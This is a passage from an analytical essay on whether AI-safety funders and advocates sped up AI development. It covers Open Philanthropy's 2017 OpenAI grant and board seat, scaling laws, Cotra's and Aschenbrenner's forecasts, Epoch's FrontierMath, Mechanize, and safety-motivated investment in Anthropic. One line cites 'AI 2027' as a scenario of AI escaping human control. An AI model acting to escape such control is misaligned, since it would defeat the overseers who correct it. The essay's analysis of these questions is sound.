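Moskovitz called this a bad analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI lab, through many funding rounds, and found that investors responded to a good story and smaller milestones. He thought OpenAI would only have had to find another $30 million at some price, and that it should have been able to draw on up to $1 billion from its original funders.

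Most of that $1 billion never arrived. TechStory, citing tax filings, reports that OpenAI's non-profit received $133.2 million in donations from its founding through 2021. Subtracting Open Philanthropy's grant leaves about $103 million, the middle case in the urn example. The 1% is invented, but the comparison shows why it matters whether the pledges were paid.

More evidence came from Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI, which he co-founded, of abandoning its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's lawyer pressed Musk about how little of the promised money he had given. Musk, the largest early donor, had put in about $38 million. PC Gamer's *Gabe Newell was an enthusiastic supporter of OpenAI in 2018* describes a court filing that lists everyone else's contributions between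 2016 and 2020. Newell, who runs the games company Valve, made the second-largest of these, at just over $20 million. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was therefore probably the largest gift from anyone but Musk.

The grant also came at an awkward time for OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported Altman's testimony that Musk stopped giving $5 million a quarter after failing to get control of a proposed for-profit company in 2017. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year was half of what Musk had been giving. Altman said OpenAI was running "on a shoestring", and it raised a little under $50 million in 2018 against a goal of $100 million, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

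A private message from 2022 also suggests the money was hard to replace. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes Altman telling colleagues that the investor Reid Hoffman had "supported us in a moment where no one else would" and that OpenAI would have been in deep trouble otherwise. Altman was defending Hoffman to an angry colleague, so he may have exaggerated. But his message is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI could always have found another $30 million.

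Other documents support Moskovitz's guess. According to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk said Gabe Newell gets 'two thumbs up from me'*, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk in January 2018 that people they had convinced about AGI had a "very" large appetite for investing. OpenAI then missed its fundraising goal by half. These could both be true if rich people wanted shares in OpenAI more than they wanted to donate to it. If so, a poorer OpenAI would have turned to investors earlier, as Moskovitz guessed.

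OpenAI couldn't have set up a for-profit company much earlier than it did. The founders were already discussing a for-profit structure in August 2017, about 19 months before OpenAI announced its new company. According to Altman, OpenAI's success that year at the video game Dota 2 convinced the founders that they needed far more computing power, and therefore more money. The talks collapsed over Musk's demand for control, so running short of money sooner would not necessarily have saved them. OpenAI maintains that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, preferred a for-profit company but were open to OpenAI remaining a non-profit if it could raise enough money.

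It is unclear whether AI would have advanced faster if OpenAI had turned to investors earlier. OpenAI might have raised hundreds of millions of dollars sooner, in which case the grant delayed progress. Or it might have raised less because it had less to show them.

Stephen Fowler, a critic of the grant, noted in 2024 that OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses. That puts its total spending at roughly $32 million, so the whole grant would have covered about a year of OpenAI's work at that size. Microsoft's first investment, in 2019, was $1 billion. Unless OpenAI would have collapsed without the grant, I would be surprised if the cash advanced AI by more than a few weeks.

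The fate of the work the grant paid for is clearer. In 2019 OpenAI moved substantially all of the non-profit's intellectual property and employees to the new company, according to Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, a digest of the court filings. A year earlier Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had wondered in an email whether the big donors knew that OpenAI planned to build a "closed, for profit thing" on the talent their money had gathered. Open Philanthropy, at least, had a director on OpenAI's board at the time.

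Musk's lawyers credited early money with much more. The Decoder reports that they claimed $65.5 billion to $109.4 billion from OpenAI as the share of its gains due to Musk's contributions. At the same rate per dollar, Open Philanthropy's $30 million would account for $52 billion to $86 billion, and all the donations together for $230 billion to $384 billion, before counting the contributions of the staff or Microsoft's $13 billion. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 and the judge dismissed Musk's claims.

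### The endorsement

The grant also signaled that a cautious funder approved of OpenAI. It was larger than the combined total of Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four groups working on AI risk, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI was the best place to work on safety, even though Open Philanthropy tried to prevent that inference by explaining that it valued OpenAI's influence and that OpenAI had plenty of other money.

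Open Philanthropy wanted some of this effect. Established researchers had often ignored MIRI's warnings, but the same warnings were harder to dismiss from a lab that also did impressive research. If OpenAI made safety respectable, the benefit would reach people at Google or in universities who had never heard of Open Philanthropy.

Fowler thought the approval had helped OpenAI "safety-wash" its products, though he admitted it was unclear how much this mattered. Another critic complained that having an effective altruist on the board misled people about how public-spirited OpenAI was likely to be. Both complaints are plausible, but neither critic gave an example of a customer, regulator or investor whom the grant had reassured. The grant more plausibly influenced job seekers, who followed Open Philanthropy's views much more closely.

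### The people

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, thought the people mattered far more than the money. In 2023 he guessed that staff with effective altruist or longtermist motives had sped up AI by six months to three years by working at OpenAI. He said this was higher than the estimates of others he talked to. It is much higher than Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks for ChatGPT, although Greenblatt was counting the work of many people over several years.

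In the same discussion, Greenblatt called the grant quite likely the best that Open Philanthropy had made, judged by its counterfactual benefit. He did not think the capabilities work was good in itself. But he thought these employees had probably done more good than harm overall, through safety research and their influence on the company, and that the board seat had increased OpenAI's emphasis on alignment at a very low price. (Another participant imagined the race going 0.001% faster in exchange for 5% more focus on alignment, and Greenblatt's view has a similar shape.)

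The two opinions are compatible partly because Greenblatt didn't think the grant was responsible for most of these people being at OpenAI. Nobody in the discussion estimated the share it was responsible for, which greatly affects the result. If the share was 1%, his range implies that the grant brought powerful AI forward by 2 to 11 days through recruitment. If it was 10%, the range implies 18 days to almost 16 weeks.

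There is a little evidence that the grant had only a small effect on recruitment to OpenAI. Amodei and Christiano, two of the most important safety-minded researchers at OpenAI, were already there when Open Philanthropy announced the grant. But Fowler reported that what he had seen at conferences and on job boards suggested that the relationship had led people to work at OpenAI. That is an impression, but organisations that gave effective altruists career advice did send people to AI labs, and Open Philanthropy's involvement can only have made OpenAI easier to recommend.

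Some of the good these employees did is public, including Christiano's work on RLHF. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new alignment effort, Superalignment, over the next four years. One forum user took this as proof that the grant had been worthwhile.

Another pointed out that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI already had, while the amount used to train AI was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total grew that fast, it would be 311 times larger after four years, and a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.1% of it. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders left. Even at the time, the promise was weak evidence for the grant, because nobody had shown that the grant led to it.

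### The board seat

Influence through a board seat was supposed to be the grant's main benefit, and it is the hardest to trace. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them, but that it is hard to show what difference any one director makes. The best evidence of benefit is second-hand. A forum user remembered Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, saying that the seat had led to positive changes but that a confidentiality agreement kept her from describing them.

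Karnofsky was on the board when it approved the for-profit company, a decision critics treat as the moment when OpenAI went wrong. The design did have some protections. The non-profit board controlled the company, and most directors were independent and held no shares in it, so the board could dismiss the chief executive even after investors had put in billions of dollars. It is unclear how much of this was Karnofsky's doing.

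Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a conflict of interest. His wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped to found Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year, and one commentator has speculated that Karnofsky recommended her. Alexander later counted two board seats among the movement's achievements, probably Toner's and Tasha McCauley's.

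Their testimony in the Musk case suggests that the board had limited control over OpenAI by then. Heath quotes McCauley's deposition, in which she confirmed several incidents that led the board to dismiss Altman. He had not told the board about ChatGPT before its release. OpenAI had also tested GPT-4 in India without the required safety review, and Altman had misrepresented whether later changes to the model had been reviewed or needed to be. If this is right, the directors learned about ChatGPT, which set off the race between Google and Microsoft, only after the public had it.

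The board had also tried to add a safety expert, considering Christiano, Cotra and two others. Toner testified that Altman contributed significantly to a deadlock and tended to propose people with commercial startup experience instead.

On 17 November 2023, Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora, dismissed Altman. Sutskever delivered the news (Mollman, 2023). The next day a forum user wrote that having safety-minded people on the board still looked like a good bet, but worried that Altman might return and remove them. Sutskever withdrew his support for the dismissal because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed, and Altman returned within days on the condition that the old board leave. Altman told the court in 2026 that the dispute had been about miscommunication and a breakdown of trust, and denied that the board had fired him for lying.

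Moskovitz later remarked that the attempt to remove Altman had shown how hard it is to remove someone from power without a smoking gun. The board seats carried real formal power, but that was not enough once employees and Microsoft were ready to follow Altman elsewhere. The dismissal may also have done harm, because the directors had previously been able to block appointments they disliked, and afterwards Altman had a board he had helped to choose.

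By February 2025 only D'Angelo and Altman remained from the board of November 2023. Toberoff (2025), a lawyer for investors including Musk's company xAI, named the directors in a letter offering to buy OpenAI's assets. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it, and a committee of the foundation's board oversees safety and security across both.

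Christiano joined that board and that committee in 2026, three years after the old board considered him and deadlocked. I would give the 2017 grant almost no credit for his appointment. He is connected to the grant as one of the advisers in Open Philanthropy's disclosure, but he was at OpenAI before it was made, and between the grant and his appointment he founded a research organisation and worked for the US government on AI safety.

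One forum user argued that the real mistake was failing to keep the board seat. Open Philanthropy had paid for a seat at what became the leading AI company, then seemed to make little effort to keep it when Karnofsky left. Karnofsky has described the seat as lasting "a few years" at a crucial early time, so Open Philanthropy may never have expected to hold it for longer. Even so, the grant's main benefit was influence over a company that would matter most much later, and that influence ended before then.

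### Whether the grant was plainly bad in 2017

Any of these effects could make the grant look bad in hindsight. Whether it was a bad decision at the time depends on what Open Philanthropy could have known in March 2017. At least one person, the blogger Ben Hoffman, objected publicly within weeks. He argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI was harmful whichever way its research turned out.

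If OpenAI's research was leading towards superintelligence, OpenAI was a credible rival to DeepMind, which would otherwise have had a comfortable lead and could have taken its time over safety. Two labs that distrusted each other would be tempted to cut corners, and OpenAI's plan to publish its results would help others compete. If the research was not leading there, OpenAI was drawing money, talent and attention away from groups such as MIRI that worked directly on long-run alignment, and it would take up Karnofsky's time too.

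Hoffman thought the second possibility more likely, so he mainly expected displacement. The race he considered less likely did happen, although it was between Microsoft and Google and took more than five years to start.

Several people disagreed with Hoffman in the comments. One pointed out that DeepMind already had competitors before OpenAI existed, because Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had large research groups. Another thought DeepMind's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol had done far more than OpenAI to start a race, because it had alarmed governments and scientists across Asia. Someone else said that people close to OpenAI had already abandoned the idea of publishing everything, partly because of the safety-minded staff and Karnofsky's arrival. Hoffman conceded that he might have overrated DeepMind's lead.

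His argument also doesn't settle whether the grant was a mistake, because it is mostly against founding OpenAI, which others had done 15 months earlier. Someone who fully agreed with him could still have supported buying a seat on the board of a harmful organisation, if the seat gave enough influence and the money made little difference.

Karnofsky defended the grant in roughly those terms on the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2023, ten months before OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman. He accepted that faster AI leaves less time to prepare and is bad, all else equal. But he thought OpenAI had set some good precedents and cared more about the risks than whatever company would probably have existed in its place. He called the grant "a completely different thing" from OpenAI's overall effect, because much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions. The transcript that circulated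 on the forum is garbled where he gives his verdict, and one reader thought he was very uncertain. The most natural reading is that he considered it one of Open Philanthropy's better grants.

The argument resumed in 2024, when Fowler wrote that the grant had been so obviously bad that nobody who recommended it should make decisions about AI safety again. He argued that OpenAI was neglecting safety and that this had always been likely, because organisations rarely turn down huge profits and power. OpenAI's non-profit status didn't reassure him, since a small group of private citizens still ran it and stood to gain if they succeeded.

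Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that the argument for the grant had never been that OpenAI should go faster, and that even if OpenAI was bad, that wouldn't show the grant was bad. Fowler then objected more specifically that the board had failed to remove Altman, that the relationship had drawn people to OpenAI, and that the money had gone directly to an organisation trying to build AGI. The same $30 million could have funded a group with MIRI's 2017 budget for about a decade, or saved around 1,300 children's lives.

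Shlegeris had a good answer about the board's failure. When the directors dismissed Altman, traders on prediction markets thought he might well stay out. If he had, Fowler would presumably have counted the board seat as a triumph. Under hits-based giving, the failure alone doesn't make the grant a bad bet. Fowler said this changed his view slightly, but he thought Open Philanthropy had known OpenAI much better than the traders did.

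Shlegeris's first reply is weaker than it looks. Another participant quoted Open Philanthropy's statement that general support would probably be beneficial on its own, which implies that in 2017 it thought giving OpenAI more money was mildly good. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that OpenAI was then spending most of its effort on advancing AI research. So the possible harm was visible at the time, and Hoffman described it within weeks.

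That doesn't show that the grant was plainly bad. OpenAI already existed, the grant was small compared with the funding that followed, and in 2017 a seat on its board could reasonably have seemed worth $30 million. But in its published case for the grant, Open Philanthropy listed several ways OpenAI's progress might make the partnership more valuable, and did not estimate how much the grant itself might add to that progress.

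## Scaling advocacy, forecasts and the founding of Mechanize

Critics also accuse the people donors paid to warn about AI of persuading others to build it. To warn convincingly about superintelligence, a writer has to argue that it is possible, and the warning is more urgent if superintelligence might come soon. An engineer or investor who accepts both points may decide to build or fund it.

How much a warning about AI helps developers build it depends on what the warning contains. The idea that machines could outthink people gives a reader a reason to care about AI, but no plan. A forecast adds a date, and a scaling law helps a developer budget for a training run by relating its size to the improvement they can expect.

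### The scaling laws of 2020

A scaling law is a formula that can cover training data and computing power as well as a model's size. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes and measured how badly each one predicted the next piece of text. Researchers call this error the loss. When data and training time were plentiful, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N:

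L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, where N_c is about 8.8 × 10¹³

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, a fall of about 5%. Halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times larger. The returns were poor but remarkably regular, and the trend held over six orders of magnitude in model size.

Small falls in loss also add up. The largest models in the study had about 1.5 billion parameters, and the formula gives a loss of 2.30 at that size. For a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, it gives 1.60. This drop doubles the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next piece of text, from about 10% to 20%.

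Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how best to use a fixed amount of computation. The best model size grew roughly as computation to the power 0.73, so a developer with ten times the computation should train a model about five times larger on about twice as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this conclusion with leading to large models such as GPT-3. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that Kaplan and colleagues had overestimated how large models should be and that data should grow about as fast as model size, but by then several companies had already trained very large models.

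All ten authors worked at OpenAI, and Kaplan was also a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University. Dario Amodei guided the project. In the paper, the authors said they aimed to predict performance and use computing power efficiently, and they did not argue that the work was safety research. But people worried about AI risk were involved. The authors thanked Christiano and Ajeya Cotra for discussions and comments on drafts, and several of the authors later helped found Anthropic.

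OpenAI presumably paid for nearly all of the work, though Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant was still running for much of this period and some of that money may have helped. More directly, Open Philanthropy recommended $55,000 to Johns Hopkins for initial research by Kaplan and Brice Ménard on the principles underlying neural network training and performance, which is very close to the subject of the paper. But Kaplan and colleagues thanked Ménard only for discussions and feedback, and named no outside funder. The grant shows that Open Philanthropy supported one of the lead authors on this topic, but not that it paid for the scaling laws.

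Someone else would almost certainly have found the regularity. Researchers at Baidu had reported power laws for several kinds of neural network in 2017, and another group published similar predictions at about the time Kaplan and his colleagues finished. OpenAI was more unusual in how readily it acted on the result. Kaplan and his nine coauthors all worked on GPT-3 too, which OpenAI described in a paper four months later. The formula is therefore hard to separate from OpenAI's decision to spend heavily on scale. The larger worry for a safety funder, which Christiano conceded, is that safety-minded researchers helped to train these models at all.

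### DeepMind's first investor and Altman's remark

Contacts between people who feared AI and people who wanted to build it go back much further. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, in 2000 and became the best-known writer on the danger of superintelligence. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2010, when they were looking for money to start DeepMind. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, the investor Peter Thiel.

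Thiel was also the institute's most important donor at the time, so he helped pay for the warnings, the conference where the founders spoke, and the company. Open Philanthropy did not exist yet, so this episode can't be part of its record, but it could be part of the record of the Singularity Institute's early donors.

Hassabis and Legg didn't need Yudkowsky to persuade them that general AI was possible. Legg had finished a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008, and Hassabis had wanted to build AI for most of his life. But they needed money when few investors took the idea seriously. They might have reached Thiel another way, or found a different backer a year or two later. Raising money for AI became much easier after 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The introduction is documented and probably mattered to DeepMind, but any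 figure for how much sooner it brought powerful AI would be a guess.

Sam Altman made a far stronger claim on 3 February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, when he wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the post, which Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces, Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Yudkowsky thought AGI was likely to kill everyone, so the compliment was barbed, and Smoking Robot read it as a retort to a critic.

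Altman's account of why he helped start OpenAI is good evidence, and other evidence supports it. In an email to Musk in May 2015, he doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and suggested that someone other than Google should develop it first. People who thought AI was harmless would have had much less reason to worry about which company did so. Both men had been impressed by Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which drew on many of Yudkowsky's ideas. It is therefore well documented that fear of AI helped to create OpenAI, but Yudkowsky's personal share is much less clear.

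The phrase "than anyone else" is hard to take literally. Yudkowsky did not invent the transformer, design the chips or pay for the training runs. DeepMind's results and Google's purchase of the company in 2014 also drew strong interest to AGI. Without Yudkowsky, Altman and Musk might have started a lab later, or supported an existing one.

One participant in an online discussion of Yudkowsky's record took a more favourable view. They thought it a clear win that DeepMind and OpenAI led the field, because the likely alternatives were financial firms or large technology companies with no interest in the danger. On that view, the introductions put more safety-minded people in the lead, even if they also sped up development. The benefit depends on how much of the founders' concern for safety survived commercial competition, and at OpenAI competition has weakened that concern.

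### Biological anchors and *Situational Awareness*

Open Philanthropy paid directly for its own forecast, a draft report Cotra released in 2020 on when developers might be able to afford transformative AI. The report used "biological anchors", which are estimates from biology of how much computation training such a system might take.

The lowest anchor was a human lifetime. If a brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person takes about 10⁹ seconds (some 30 years) to grow up and learn a profession, the total is 10²⁴ operations. The highest was evolution, with about 10⁴¹ operations for all the nervous systems in our ancestry. Cotra weighted these anchors and several in between, then projected how quickly chips would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and companies would spend more. Her median date was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

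The funding is easy to trace because Cotra worked for the funder and the forecast was meant to guide its grants. There is much less evidence that the report influenced AI developers. A median forecast 30 years away was unlikely to make an investor hurry, and OpenAI had published its scaling laws and trained GPT-3 before the draft came out. Cotra's comments on the scaling-law paper are documented, but there is no sign that they changed OpenAI's plans.

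The report could have sped AI up indirectly, by convincing effective altruists that they should work on AI. Some of them would have joined AI companies. This is conjecture, and the effect would be a small part of the six months to three years of speedup that Greenblatt attributed to all such staff at OpenAI. GPT-3 also gave anyone who tried it a reason to work on AI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays from June 2024, was much more exciting reading for an investor. Aschenbrenner had worked for the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grantmaking body, and then on OpenAI's Superalignment team. He argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. In his central calculation, he assumed that computing power for training and the efficiency of algorithms would each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year. Together, these would multiply effective computing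 power by about ten each year, or 10,000 over four years. He added gains from turning chatbots into agents that could use tools and work for longer.

Aschenbrenner also warned that AI companies had poor security, that alignment was unsolved and that China might steal the technology. He expected the US government to take over AGI development, and thought it should. The essays combined a warning, a forecast and an argument for winning a race, so readers could act on whichever part they liked.

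No safety funder seems to have paid for the *Situational Awareness* essays, though FTX's fund had employed their author two years before. Grants did pay for some of the evidence. Jaime Sevilla, who directs the forecasting group Epoch AI, has said that the essays relied heavily on Epoch's work, and Open Philanthropy was one of Epoch's main funders. Much of the argument would have held without Epoch, since OpenAI had published a chart of rapidly growing training runs in 2018.

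The essays' best-documented effect on investment is the hedge fund that Aschenbrenner started and named after them. Its backers included Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub. By 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. This sum isn't extra spending on AI, because when a hedge fund buys shares from another investor, the company gets no new money.

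Its effect on governments is harder to establish. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The proposal resembled Aschenbrenner's, but the commissioners may not have got the idea from him. The largest builders needed no encouragement from him, since news reports in March 2024, three months before the essays came out, had already described plans by Microsoft and OpenAI for a data centre costing as much as $100 billion.

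### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Epoch is a clearer case for a funding record because grants paid for the organisation itself. Since 2022, its researchers have tracked the computing power, data and algorithms behind AI models and used their findings to forecast what comes next. Open Philanthropy recommended $1.96 million for it in June 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* (2022). Open Philanthropy also lists a general grant of $6.9 million and about $189,000 for "worldview investigations" of AI. In February 2025 it recommended another $4.1 million over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025). (Good Ventures is the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.) These grants total $13.2 million, all categorised under potential risks from advanced AI.

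Epoch's data can help a government prepare for AI, a safety researcher choose what to work on, or a company plan its next training run. Sevilla wanted the work to be useful to people whatever they thought of AI's risks. A funder who expects good information to help cautious people more than reckless ones has to hope that cautious people act on it faster.

In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems so hard that the best models then solved about 2% of them. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch disclosed only after that announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the company's role.

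Tamay Besiroglu, a founder of Epoch, admitted that it should have been more open. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier, and he said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch was keeping a separate set to check the results.

The secrecy was a problem of trust, but any acceleration came from the benchmark itself. It gave OpenAI a hard test for its models, and developers use such tests to decide which training methods work. OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write one without Epoch, so the benchmark probably saved it little time. Still, by 2024 a group supported by safety grants was also doing paid work for a leading AI company.

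### Mechanize

In April 2025 Besiroglu and two colleagues, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, left Epoch to found Mechanize. They wanted to automate the whole economy as soon as possible by building simulated workplaces where AI agents could learn to do people's jobs. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) described the public reaction to the company's plan for the "full automation of all work". *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* (Arab Times, 2025) reported that one of Epoch's directors sarcastically welcomed the news as a birthday present.

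Epoch's official account wished the founders luck. On the Effective Altruism Forum, some users took this as approval and were angry that money meant for safety had supported people who now wanted to speed AI up. Others thought the anger was misplaced, since the founders had long publicly criticised the usual arguments for AI risk, and Barnett in particular had never hidden his views. He still considered himself an effective altruist, and complained that a prominent member of the movement had called him a "sellout and traitor".

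Much of the argument was about Epoch's purpose. Its defenders said it had always studied AI's progress without taking a position on safety. Its critics pointed out that it had raised money and advertised jobs on the forum, where readers could reasonably assume it shared their concerns. Sevilla, who stayed at Epoch, said he had helped start it to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had grown more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He now supported faster development on balance, so that people would benefit sooner.

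One user asked whether Epoch should return unspent donations. In early 2023 Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025, so it might have spent safety donors' money after its leaders' views had changed. The user compared this to a progressive political group that moves to the centre while still spending progressives' donations. But the donors had also received the research they paid for. Another user thought funders should learn to look at an organisation's views as well as its proposals.

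Open Philanthropy does not seem to have commented publicly on the departures. It had recommended its last grant to Epoch two months earlier, and nothing public shows whether it knew of the founders' plans. There is also no evidence for the suspicion, common at the time, that Mechanize would use tests built at Epoch. It is documented that grants funded Epoch while the founders worked there and built up their expertise and reputations. Whether they would have started a similar company without those years is conjecture, and whether a funder is responsible for what former grantees do is a separate question.

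Several forum users doubted that Mechanize would accelerate anything, because most startups with grand ambitions fail. That argument now looks weak. Mechanize narrowed its work to software, where it is easier to check whether an agent has succeeded. Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up*, describes its product as training environments, each with a prompt, a working codebase and a grader for the agent's work. The grader does the job that human raters do in RLHF. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company still aims to automate every knowledge worker's job.

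In April 2026 Mechanize raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, according to the Chinese news report *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (凤凰网, 2026). The amount raised was less than Epoch had received in grants. The investors included Patrick Collison, Nat Friedman, Dwarkesh Patel and Adam D'Angelo, an OpenAI director who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. A month later Mechanize released a test that gives an agent 24 hours to write, from scratch, a working emulator of the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console.

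By August Google was negotiating a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, about $43 million for each of Mechanize's 35 or so staff. Dina reports that Google would hire some of them to evaluate and develop its models and take a non-exclusive licence to the technology. 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), another Chinese report, said on 12 September that Google had completed the deal. According to his LinkedIn profile, Besiroglu joined Google DeepMind in August.

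The price shows that Google valued the team highly, but it doesn't measure how much the team would speed up AI. Christiano's figures for ChatGPT imply that each 1% added to AI investment speeds up AI by roughly three days. Google's $1.5 billion is at most 0.5% of what the four big technology companies planned to spend in 2025, which gives about a day and a half. A one-off payment would have a smaller effect, and other companies sell similar environments. But a few people with the right skills can matter more than their price suggests, and better coding agents can speed up AI research.

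The founders' early defence has also weakened. Barnett presented Mechanize as a bet on automating ordinary work rather than on the "geniuses in a data center" that some AI companies hoped to build. An investor in Mechanize told the forum that such geniuses were more worrying. But the company's first product trains agents to write software, the skill an automated AI researcher needs most. Some of its staff also went to a lab that is trying to build such a researcher.

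### When one act earns both entries

Defenders of the early warnings reply that the warnings also created the field of AI safety. The Spectator links Yudkowsky to DeepMind and OpenAI, and calls him a key thinker behind effective altruism. Without his writing there would probably have been fewer alignment researchers, less money to pay them and less public concern when capable models arrived. If his influence on OpenAI's founders counts against him in the record, his influence on many of the company's critics should count in his favor.

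The two entries needn't be the same size, because builders had more reasons besides the warnings to enter AI than safety researchers did. After 2012, AI companies could attract builders with impressive results, high salaries and the prospect of profit. Hardly anything comparable drew people into alignment research, and some of the most famous scientists now worried about AI, including Hinton, spoke out only after seeing what large models could do. If, to use invented numbers, the warnings gave the safety field a ten-year head start and AI companies a one-year head start, the trade looks good. But the value of those ten years depends on what researchers did with them, and it would be considerably lower if Ngo is right that alignment work mostly advanced capabilities.

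This reply works much better for essays than for introductions. Yudkowsky could not have explained why superintelligence was dangerous without also arguing that it was possible, so his writing was bound to interest some people who wanted to build it. But he could have written it all without helping Hassabis and Legg meet Thiel. Any safety benefit from that introduction would have come from putting more careful people in charge of a leading lab, and that claim needs its own evidence.

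The same test separates Epoch's published data from some of what its staff did next. The data informed both people who wanted to slow AI down and people who wanted to build it. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI could escape human control, relied heavily on the data, as *Situational Awareness* had. Mechanize's training environments did not raise awareness of AI's risks, so a funder who accepts any responsibility for them can't offset that responsibility with the public concern that Epoch's forecasts helped create.

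## Safety-minded investors in Anthropic

Some people who feared AI invested in the companies building it. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made a fortune from Skype, took up AI safety in 2009 after a four-hour conversation with Yudkowsky. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he put more than $100 million into over 100 startups, including DeepMind. He also led the first big funding round at Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly.

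### The first $704 million

Anthropic announced on 28 May 2021 that it had raised $124 million in that round from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others. Anthropic (2021) called itself an AI safety and research company, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the goal was to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them. The announcement listed the team's work on GPT-3 and scaling laws alongside its safety papers, so investors could see that capabilities were part of the plan.

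Anthropic raised $580 million in a second round in April 2022. Bankman-Fried led the round, two of his senior colleagues took part, and Tallinn invested again. FTX supplied $500 million, about 70% of the total for both rounds, in return for non-voting shares. Anthropic, then a team of about 40, planned to build infrastructure for studying the safety of models that need a lot of computing power.

In 2022 Amodei also said that Anthropic had to build models near the state of the art, because researchers can't study the safety problems of frontier models without having one. But he thought it shouldn't race ahead, build bigger models than other labs or stir up excitement about them.

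Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that his philosophy was to "displace money that doesn't care". He had mixed feelings about Anthropic, because he welcomed a lab focused on safety but saw another competitor as "proliferation" that might speed up development. Moskovitz and Tuna said in a statement to The New York Times that they had invested "to promote safety" (quoted in Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). Bankman-Fried gave no reason in Anthropic's announcement, though he was funding other work on AI risk at the time.

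### How an investment differs from a grant

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI earned no financial return. An investment can speed up AI and give the investor influence much as a grant can, but it can also make a profit, leaving the investor with more money to give away.

Replaceability affects an investor's record differently from a grantmaker's. Tallinn defended his policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety when critics on LessWrong asked why he put money into something he feared. He argued that Anthropic's founders could have raised as much from venture capitalists, perhaps at a better valuation, but didn't want the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. A grantmaker deserves less credit and less blame for a grant that someone else would have made. An investor also deserves less blame for the company's growth if someone else would have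 bought the same shares, but still collects the profit, which a venture capitalist would probably not have spent on AI safety.

The argument is incomplete, because a venture capitalist who loses a deal to Tallinn still has the money and may invest it in another AI company. In that case, Tallinn's money adds to total AI investment even if Anthropic raises no more than it otherwise would have. The amount was small, though. Christiano's figures imply that a 1% increase in AI investment brings powerful AI three days closer. If AI investment in 2021 was $100 billion, the whole $124 million round would have brought it about nine hours closer.

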